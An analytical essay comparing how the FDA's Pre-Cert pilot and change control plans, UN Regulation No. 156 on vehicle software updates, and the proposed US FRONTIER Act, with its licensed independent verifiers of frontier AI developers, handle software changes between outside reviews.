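Software companies often change their products several times between audits. Regulators of medical devices and cars have therefore had to decide which changes an outsider must see before they reach users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried to certify the companies, then settled for approving planned changes in advance. Under the UN's vehicle rules, authorities certify a carmaker's system for managing updates and must also approve each type of vehicle.

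### The idea of precertification

The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that wants to change the device significantly usually has to apply again. The legal framework dates from 1976 and now offers three main routes to market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most moderate-risk devices go through a "510(k)", in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A "De Novo" request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no such equivalent.

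In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that analyses heart rhythms. The FDA would appraise the company first. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the agency would then decide whether a particular product needed a review, give it a shorter one if it did, and then check how the product performed in use.

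Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies.

The appraisals assessed qualities such as patient safety, product quality and responsibility for cybersecurity. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report on the pilot, lists 12 elements that the agency examined, including leadership, staff, risk management, change control, outsourced work, testing and maintenance after release. Most of these would also fit in a boiler company's quality manual.

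But the FDA also wanted to see results. Its appraisers met engineers, clinical staff and customer service teams, and found companies at three levels of maturity. At the first, a company could show that it followed its own procedures. At the second, it also collected measurements that supported the safety of its products. At the third, it could give examples of using those measurements to improve a product or procedure. The FDA found such data more informative than a review of the procedures alone.

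### How the FDA tested the idea

FDA staff first went back to applications the agency had already decided and considered whether a summary of a company appraisal could have replaced some of the usual documents about how the company developed the software. Reviewers wanted either a short statement that the company had passed or a full report they could check. Anything in between left them with more questions than answers, especially if they had not seen an appraisal.

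The agency then tried the method on new products. Volunteers submitted ordinary De Novo requests, and the FDA compared its normal review with a mock application built from an appraisal and a shorter review. The mock version did not affect the real decision.

This second test yielded few devices because there were only nine participants and only De Novo products could take part. The FDA also could not legally limit the experiment to the companies it had appraised, because the conditions it sets when it accepts a De Novo device also apply to later devices of the same kind, including those from companies outside the pilot. It could not require participants to hand over extra data either. They did so voluntarily, but the FDA struggled to put data from different companies into a common form.

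The FDA set no fixed criteria for the early appraisals because it did not want to restrict the design too soon, so the appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. It also gathered 250 possible measures of a company's performance and sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and returning to the previous version).

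In its report, the FDA concluded that for moderate-risk devices as a whole, appraising the company could not replace reviewing each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity. These reviews were particularly valuable for riskier and novel devices. The agency could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought appraisals could shorten reviews by covering the practices a company uses in the same way for all its products.

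The FDA's conclusion deserves some weight because the agency had hoped to rely more on companies. Boiler regulators have long taken a similar position, requiring an inspector to accept each repair job even when the repair company is certified.

### Objections on authority and measurement

In its September 2022 report, the FDA called the scheme impractical under existing law and said a new approach would need legislation. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, mentions an expert who felt vindicated after warning early on that the FDA lacked the authority. The problems with De Novo conditions and voluntary data support this view.

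Other critics doubted that the FDA had learned how to measure a good company. In a mailing-list discussion titled *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, Jones (2022) complained that the report listed 250 metrics but seemed to be "free of any 'key findings'". (The title mistakenly names the aviation regulator instead of the FDA.) That complaint is too harsh, since the finding on moderate-risk devices is important. But the list of metrics does little to show how to identify a good company. A company that often withdraws its updates may write bad software, or it may be unusually quick to catch its mistakes.

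The pilot also assumed that rigorous development processes produce safe software. With only nine volunteers and few devices, it could not seriously test that assumption. In 2020 the FDA said it needed more testing to understand how health benefits might appear in data from real-world use.

Pate, replying in the same discussion, pointed out that even "simple changes" to software can have unintended effects, and he thought that development teams differ widely in their ability to limit them. A good record with past updates may therefore be weak evidence about the next one, particularly if the team has changed.

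### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022, three months after the report, Congress gave the FDA a much narrower power than Pre-Cert would have needed. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA had proposed such plans in 2019, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes specified in advance.

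The current guidance on plans for AI devices dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the maker must implement the changes exactly as the plan provides. The version issued eight months earlier, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains in detail what a plan should contain:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often the maker expects to update the device. It states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every device will get it or only those at certain hospitals.
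- The modification protocol specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results needed to pass. It also covers how the maker will release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "improve the model" would be too vague. The test data should be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

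If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped. Approval of the plan also depends partly on an assessment of the company. For devices that need premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the company's manufacturing controls do not meet the quality rules. For 510(k) devices, it can refuse on that ground only if the failure is likely to create a serious health risk.

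### A change inside a plan and one outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the AI model on more data to reduce false alarms. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose that the original version detects 90% of unstable episodes and the plan allows retraining to lower that rate by at most three percentage points.

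The maker retrains the model and runs the tests in the plan. In the tests, false alarms fall significantly and detection stays within three points of the original. The maker updates the labelling, tells the hospitals, records the change and releases it without needing to ask the FDA again.

The maker must always compare an update with the original version, so detection cannot fall below 87% however many updates it releases. If the maker could compare each update with the previous one, five updates that each lost three points would lower detection to 75%. Section 515C contains a similar safeguard for competitors' devices. A company that wants to show its product is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

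In the second scenario, the retrained model detects as many episodes and gives as many false alarms as before. But the maker notices that it can now also predict instability before it begins, and wants to say so on the label. The plan has no tests for predictions, so the maker needs a new authorisation. The procedure works here because the maker noticed the new ability, which the planned tests of alarms and detection would not have found.

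A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the maker tests it. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one the plan specified. The company must then submit a new application, even though the FDA had approved the change itself.

### Fibresolve: a real change under a plan

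Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds another type of AI model and uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If that information is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

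The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version found 37 of the 83 cases (44.6%), and the first found 34 (41.0%). The new version also correctly cleared three more of the patients without the disease. These gains were too small to show that the new version was better, but the plan did not require that. It required the new version to meet the same overall targets as the first for finding cases and clearing patients without the disease. The developers tested it against minimums of 30% and 80% respectively, and it exceeded both. It also had to be less than ten percentage points worse than the first version on each measure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, well within that margin.

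On its own, the ten-point margin was generous, because a fall of that size from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the cases the first version had caught. The developers kept the 300 patients out of the training data, but they already knew how the first version had performed on them. If they keep testing later versions on the same patients, the test will gradually become less independent.

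The case also shows that a plan can cover quite a large change, including a new type of model. But according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give a maker blanket permission to replace its model or let the device learn on its own.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the new power. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Dabek and colleagues, who identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans.

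Use may be growing. The software company IntuitionLabs cites a figure of 10.2% for devices authorised in 2025, taken from another firm's count. According to *AEGIS*, more than 1,500 AI devices had reached the US market by June 2026, and makers generally leave them unchanged or put each change through a controlled assessment. *AEGIS* also warns that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot detect a gradual decline in accuracy, because this is not in itself a reportable event.

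Dabek and colleagues said they did not know what was holding makers back. One likely reason is that a company has to know, when it first applies, what it will later want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses an EU proposal to adopt similar plans, says that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate these changes.

Generative AI devices, which can produce free text, are even harder to cover with a change plan. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper from the same year suggests makers could rerun benchmark tests on modified devices. But if a second AI model grades the answers, someone also has to show that its grades are reliable. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for showing this.

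### UN Regulation No. 156

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules use a system called type approval. A national authority, or a testing service working for it, tests a representative vehicle, and the carmaker can then build and sell copies of it. This system suited cars that changed little after leaving the factory. But carmakers now also want to add functions such as driver assistance to cars that people already own, as Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained in a presentation on the new rules.

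UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since January 22, 2021, requires a carmaker to have a "software update management system", a set of procedures for planning, checking, delivering and recording updates. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate for up to three years, the same term as an R Certificate. The authority can check the company at any time and can withdraw the certificate. The carmaker must report changes that affect the certificate, and the authority then decides whether to make new checks.

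The company needs this certificate before it can get approval for a vehicle type under the regulation. For that approval, the authority or its testing service tests a vehicle to confirm that the company has put its documented measures into practice. The vehicle approvals remain valid if the company's certificate later expires. Without this rule, a lapse could affect the approval of every model the company had sold.

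A third element, the RXSWIN, connects the approved type to the software in an individual car. It is a software identification number in which X stands for the UN regulation that covers the relevant part of the vehicle. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which comes under Regulation No. 79, so the number starts with "RX79", followed by the carmaker's own number for that version of the steering software.

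An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. The carmaker keeps a register of all the software each number covers, with checksums or similar data that would reveal an altered file. If the numbers are not stored in the car, the carmaker must instead declare its software versions to the authority, and the inspector must be able to read those versions from the car.

### One steering update, from the engineers to the driver

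Suppose a carmaker wants to change how strongly a car corrects its own steering when it drifts out of its lane. Under the UN rules (2021), the engineers first identify the cars that should receive the update. They check that it is compatible with the last known hardware and software in those cars, and look for other systems that depend on the steering software.

The company then has to decide whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. An update does so if it changes a value used in the approval, adds a function, or means that the earlier test results no longer apply. Here the correction is stronger than in the car the authority tested, so the old results probably do not cover it. The company must apply for an extension of the steering approval or for a new one. The authority may accept that the car still complies or may require more tests. If it grants the approval, the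 software gets a new RXSWIN.

If the engineers had only corrected a spelling mistake in a steering menu, the company could have recorded its reasons and released the update under the existing number. The company must also consider safety systems that no UN regulation covers, but it makes that assessment itself.

Before installation, the car shows the driver what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take. The car must have enough power to finish the update and to recover if it fails. If driving during installation could be unsafe, the company must prevent it. If the update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. Afterwards, the driver learns whether the update worked.

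The weak point is that the carmaker itself decides whether an update affects an approval. A boiler inspector accepts a repair before the work starts, but a carmaker contacts the authority only if it believes it needs to. It must record which systems the update may affect and whether it sought approval, so an auditor can find a wrong decision later, perhaps after the update has reached thousands of cars.

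### Two authorities and cars no longer in production

A carmaker can get its company certificate from one country's authority and a vehicle approval from another's. In March 2026 Germany reported a case where this had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. Germany proposed that both come from the same authority. The UK replied that the management system covers the whole company, so the change would have large consequences for carmakers that deal with several authorities. In May the two countries submitted a proposal on the subject with France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

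Germany's concern seems reasonable. An authority that approves a car relies on the company's procedures, but may know little more than that the company passed if a different authority examined them. The FDA's reviewers had the same difficulty with brief summaries of appraisals. Sharing the full assessment might solve the problem without forcing carmakers to use a single authority.

Older cars present another difficulty, because type approval developed around production. A carmaker may need to extend an approval to update cars it stopped building years ago. A proposal from May 2026 would make clear that it can, and would allow separate approvals for software in new cars and in cars already on the road.

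### How much each system needs to know in advance

Pre-Cert, change plans and Regulation No. 156 all let companies release some changes without a new outside review, but they depend on different kinds of foresight.

| System | What someone must know in advance | Who judges a change before release |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Cert, as proposed | That the company can handle changes it has not yet thought of | The company, and the FDA where a product still needs review |
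| Change control plan | Which changes the maker will want, and which tests would show that they are safe | The company, using tests and limits the FDA has approved |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Which approved parts of the vehicle the update will affect | The company, and the authority if the update affects an approval |

Change plans require the maker to look furthest ahead, because it has to describe a change when it applies for approval, possibly years before making it. It must know which results matter, though it doesn't have to predict the exact result. The advantage is that the FDA can examine the tests before the company has an update it is eager to release.

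Under Regulation No. 156, a carmaker can devise an update long after the authority has approved the car, as long as the carmaker works out the update's effects before release. This is manageable for steering, since engineers know which software controls it and the steering rules specify what to test. But an update to one system can affect another in a way the engineers miss, and the authority may then never learn of the effect.

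Both systems work best for software with a limited job. An intensive care alarm either sounds or stays silent, so a few well-chosen measurements cover most of what matters. A single round of training may change how a general-purpose AI model behaves in many kinds of conversation, as OpenAI found with an update in April 2025. The developer could still choose some tests in advance and compare each version with the original, but it could not safely assume that changes those tests did not cover were harmless.

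## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers for AI developers

A general-purpose AI model can change in ways nobody thought to test for, so some lawmakers want outsiders to keep watching the developer between releases. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would have the government license private verifiers to do this. These independent verification organisations (IVOs) would judge whether the largest developers keep the risk of catastrophe low enough.

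### Ball's opt-in scheme and California's SB 813

An earlier version of the idea was voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that chose to take part. These bodies would check that a developer met "a heightened standard of care", and certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when customers misused their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the fraudster but would find it much harder to sue the developer.

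Ball wanted several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because nobody yet knew which approach would work best. He expected a central regulator to adapt too slowly. Like the Carnegie Endowment, he preferred to regulate companies rather than models. Developers were already changing their models' weights almost weekly, so a certificate for one model would soon be out of date.

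A developer could choose the most lenient body, so Ball included safeguards to keep bodies from competing by lowering their standards. A careless developer could also stay out of the scheme and accept the risk of lawsuits. A boiler repair company cannot opt out in states that require the R Certificate.

In 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar bill, SB 813. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

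The FRONTIER Act keeps the licensed private bodies but makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers. It protects the verifiers from lawsuits but gives developers no such protection in return for being assessed.

### Which developers the bill covers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill came out of a broader plan for a Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The draft of that plan already defined IVOs (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*).

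The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
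| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

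Because a company must pass both the revenue and the spending test, some capable developers would have few duties. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on a powerful model but earned only $20 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an auditor. The same gap is larger in the state laws because their revenue threshold is much higher.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising them would spare small companies from the rules as computing power gets cheaper. But if better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to bring that developer under the rules.

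### The yearly compliance audit

The audit for large developers closely resembles the one in the Illinois law, both in what the auditor must report and in its rules on conflicts of interest. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence.

The bill improves on the Illinois law by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A developer with a very lax framework could then break the law even if it followed that framework. But each developer still identifies its own risk thresholds, and the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to set common ones.

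The auditor has a right to access all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job. The developer can limit how the auditor uses this access, for instance by forbidding notes or copies and requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits protect trade secrets and model weights, but they also make it harder to compare the figures in one record with those in another, which would have exposed Poly Implant Prothèse.

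### How an IVO would assess a developer

An IVO carries out an adequacy assessment, which judges whether a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks the developer finds are good enough. An IVO should therefore not pass a developer that faithfully follows a poor plan, although a compliance audit would. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

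The IVO chooses how often to report but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal opportunity to soften the findings first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations. The IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

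The developer does not have to follow the recommendations. It can face penalties if it refuses access, fails to reply or misrepresents what it has done, but the bill sets no penalty for openly declining to fix a problem. One clause requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", so later regulations might require developers to fix problems, but that clause is in the part on licensing IVOs and may apply only to them.

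Developers can also release models between reports. If an IVO reports on March 1 and the developer releases a much more capable model on March 10, the next regular report may not arrive until September 1. If the IVO decides that its earlier finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. But it has no deadline for making that decision, and the developer can release the model without waiting for it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

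### Benefits against risks

The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

The bill gives no formula, but the natural one compares expected values. If a model's expected benefit is *B*, the probability of a catastrophe is *p* and the loss would be *L*, the model passes when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes.

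Suppose the developer could reduce that chance to 0.1% with a safeguard costing $100 million. It would cut the expected loss by $9 billion, so it is obviously worth buying. On this reading, the developer could skip it because the model already passes. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every precaution whose benefit clearly exceeded its cost.

The result also depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. In this example the model fails if that chance is above 5%. One competent assessor might estimate 1% and another 10%, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes that could show which estimate is closer.

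The test also allows more risk from a more useful model. Boiler rules instead set a fixed minimum, so the bottom of Loy-Lange's tank needed the same thickness of steel regardless of how much cardboard the company sold. A fixed minimum can be wasteful, but an inspector can check it with a gauge, and the owner cannot lower it by forecasting higher sales. Under the test, a developer has an incentive to forecast large benefits, and it will know more about its commercial plans than the IVO does.

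### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

To apply for a licence, an organisation must send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan describes the benchmarks and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will follow up on deficiencies, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Panels of experts in particular risks can advise the Under Secretary on the application.

Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. If read strictly, the second requirement may be impossible to meet, because no known set of tests can ensure this for the most capable models. The Under Secretary would probably have to read "adequate" generously to license anyone.

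The bill sets no expiry date for the licence, whereas an R Certificate lasts three years. But the Under Secretary must revoke the licence on certain grounds, including a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, a loss of independence and methods that new technology has made obsolete.

An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the test, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Under a comparable rule, Kickham's inspection agency would have faced losing its authorisation over the Loy-Lange tank, because its inspector accepted the repair without commenting on the thin metal. The rule gives an IVO a strong incentive to look for faults, but it may also encourage an IVO to protect itself by listing every conceivable problem in every report, which would make the serious ones harder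 to see.

Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue the IVO. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it has assessed, except for death or serious injury that results from wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. An IVO that followed the rules would have a complete defence.

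The immunity has a practical reason. The bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe as high as the state laws do, and few small firms would take on work that exposed them to claims of that size. But the French judgments against TÜV Rheinland gave other certifiers a financial reason to check purchase records. Under the July text, a careless IVO mainly risks losing its licence. Limited liability, with a cap or compulsory insurance, would keep some of the financial pressure.

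### The 72-hour referral, emergency orders and penalties

If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If the weakness is serious but the risk is not yet imminent, the IVO only includes it in its report.

The Secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

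An order normally also covers versions of the model that the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It extends to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. A developer therefore could not escape an order by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would limit the release controls the administration already uses.

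| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Operating without a current registration | $10,000 a day |
| Breaking the rules on reports, frameworks, audits or IVO assessments | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |
| Breaking an emergency order | $10 million per violation, for each day it continues |
| Wilfully breaking an emergency order | A criminal fine of $1 million per violation, ten years in prison, or both |

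The penalty for not registering is at most $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent more than $1 billion on AI. The penalties for breaking an emergency order are a much stronger deterrent, particularly for executives who could go to prison.

### Changes to a model and changes to a framework

The bill has separate rules for changes to a model and changes to the developer's framework. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, one that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. The developer must publish a report on the modified model, including any risk assessments, before or when it releases the model. The Under Secretary can also order the IVO to do another review.

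This definition is partly circular, since a developer has to know whether a change could be dangerous before it knows whether it must assess the danger. It also focuses on deployment. A developer might retrain a model so that it behaves quite differently but still offer it to the same customers through the same service. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the criteria that would determine whether this counts. Those criteria would improve on the state laws, and could follow the pattern of ASME's essential variables for welding.

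A "material modification" is a significant change to the framework, such as a higher threshold for dangerous capability or a weaker safeguard. The developer must publish a justification within 30 days after making the change, but does not need anyone's consent to make it. A repair company, by contrast, must have its inspector accept a revision of its quality manual before using it.

A developer about to exceed one of its own safety limits could therefore relax the limit, release the model and explain the change up to a month later. The IVO might criticise the change in its next report, and the relaxed framework would still have to meet the federal minimum. It would be simple to require very large developers to get the IVO's acceptance before a weaker framework took effect.

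### The bill beside the boiler system

The bill has counterparts for several parts of the boiler system, though not always in the same place.

| Role | Boiler repair | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Technical code | The NBIC and ASME's codes, which apply to every repair company | Minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, still to be written; each IVO proposes its own benchmarks |
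| Licensing body | The National Board certifies the repair company and commissions the inspector | The Under Secretary licenses the IVO; the developer only registers |
| Inspector | Accepts each job before work starts and again when it is finished | The IVO assesses the developer at least every six months |
| Report | Form R-1 or R-2 for each job, signed by the company and the inspector | A periodic report on the developer, signed by the IVO's lead assessor |
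| Stamp | The R symbol on the boiler's nameplate | None |

The bill licenses IVOs but not developers. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but this is only a registration, as in New York, and the developer holds no certificate that could be revoked. If an IVO reported that a developer was dangerously incompetent, the developer could lawfully continue unless the Secretary issued an emergency order or a court intervened.

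The lack of a settled technical standard is the more basic problem. A boiler inspector can reject a weld because it violates a written rule that applies to every company. An IVO would judge a developer against benchmarks the IVO had proposed itself, and another IVO might use different ones. This leaves room for methods to improve, as Ball intended. But a developer that gets a bad report can dispute the benchmark as well as the finding, and the public cannot easily compare reports on two companies.

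The bill also does not require anyone to accept individual models before they are used. The release of model weights would be a natural hold point, because nobody can recall the copies. The bill could require an IVO to sign off on a release of weights, or on the first use of a new model inside the company, without requiring a licence for every update.

In some respects the bill would require more of its verifiers than the boiler system does. An IVO would have to withdraw a favourable finding if new evidence undermined it, but a repair inspector has no duties after the paperwork is done. Every IVO report would also go to the Under Secretary. St. Louis did not collect repair reports when Kickham patched the tank.

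### Verifiers chosen by the companies they assess

Each developer would choose and hire its own IVO, as a repair company does with its inspection agency. The bill itself bans shared financial interests and payment by result for the compliance audit, but it leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. It does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that finds too many problems.

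Supporters can answer that an IVO has more to fear from the government than from its client. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and an IVO whose verified models fail the test must lose its licence. This answer is good if the Under Secretary often gives these checks to a competing IVO. Otherwise, a lenient IVO might go undetected until an accident. Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers would address the conflict of interest more directly.

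Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it has no equivalent of the traveler that staff sign during a boiler repair. An IVO could therefore arrive months after a developer decided to release a model and have to rely on people's memories of the reasons.

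Employees could fill some of these gaps. But according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the scheme. Any member of the public, including an employee, can report a critical safety incident in confidence. However, a developer can mislead its IVO without having an incident, and the Under Secretary is free to ignore reports from the public.

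### The supply of qualified assessors

The bill requires both expertise and independence from the industry, which narrows the pool of qualified people because few outside the large developers have worked closely with the most capable models. An IVO could train specialists or subcontract parts of the work, but it would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about another plan that relies on private assessors. It points out that the plan would require building the profession from scratch, and that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The small number of clients also weakens Ball's case for competition. If three IVOs shared five developers, losing one client could cost an IVO half its income, giving it good reason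 to keep that client happy.

A government agency would have to recruit from the same small pool, probably at lower salaries, but it would not depend on developers for contracts. With so few companies to assess, government assessors seem the better choice for now. Private IVOs would make more sense if the number of developers grew.

The shortage could also delay the scheme. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers must hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence. Even if that happened on the day the rules came out, a developer could wait about 18 months after the law passed before hiring an IVO, and the first report might take another six months. The duty would never begin if nobody qualified, and if only one IVO did, every very large developer would need it at the same time.

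### Would the bill favour the largest companies?

Licensing often protects established companies because newcomers struggle to pay for compliance. The tiers largely prevent this. Only very large developers need an IVO, and a developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the bill.

The rules could still favour large developers. The bill requires frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the companies with the most experience will have shaped many of those practices. ASME's committees face the same problem.

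The July text would also have relieved developers of many state duties by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on them for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. Developers would have had one set of rules instead of several, but states could not have added stricter ones if the federal scheme proved weak.

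Large developers have tried to shape federal law too. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. If that is right, at least one very large developer expected the FRONTIER Act's approach to do it more harm than good.

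### How deep an assessment must go

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs broad access but does not specify how sceptical they should be. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from an audit of a system over a limited period, at AAL-1, to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the developer, at AAL-4. With these levels, readers of an audit report could tell how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Customers could not tell from TÜV Rheinland's certificate for the breast implant factory that its auditors had relied on announced visits.

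The bill's yearly compliance audit would probably fall towards the lower end of the scale, because it covers a past period and the developer can restrict how the auditor handles documents. An IVO could rank higher because it monitors the developer continuously, has a right to unredacted records, and must describe any material limits on its access. But the bill does not require it to assume that the developer might be hiding something, or to test for that.

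The Under Secretary could close this gap by setting a minimum assurance level in the rules for assessments. The highest level would be expensive and intrusive, since it might need permanent access to the servers where a developer trains its models. It may also not yet be possible to do well. A sensible minimum would include at least one check that does not depend on the developer's honesty, such as comparing the fingerprint of the assessed model with that of the model in use.

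Such a level describes how thoroughly the assessor investigated, but it doesn't set how much risk the assessor should accept. Even a perfect AAL-4 audit would therefore need a better test than the bill's comparison of benefits and risks.

### The November revision and its rivals

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws. This change meets one of the main objections from Americans for Responsible Innovation and means a weak federal scheme would do less harm. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

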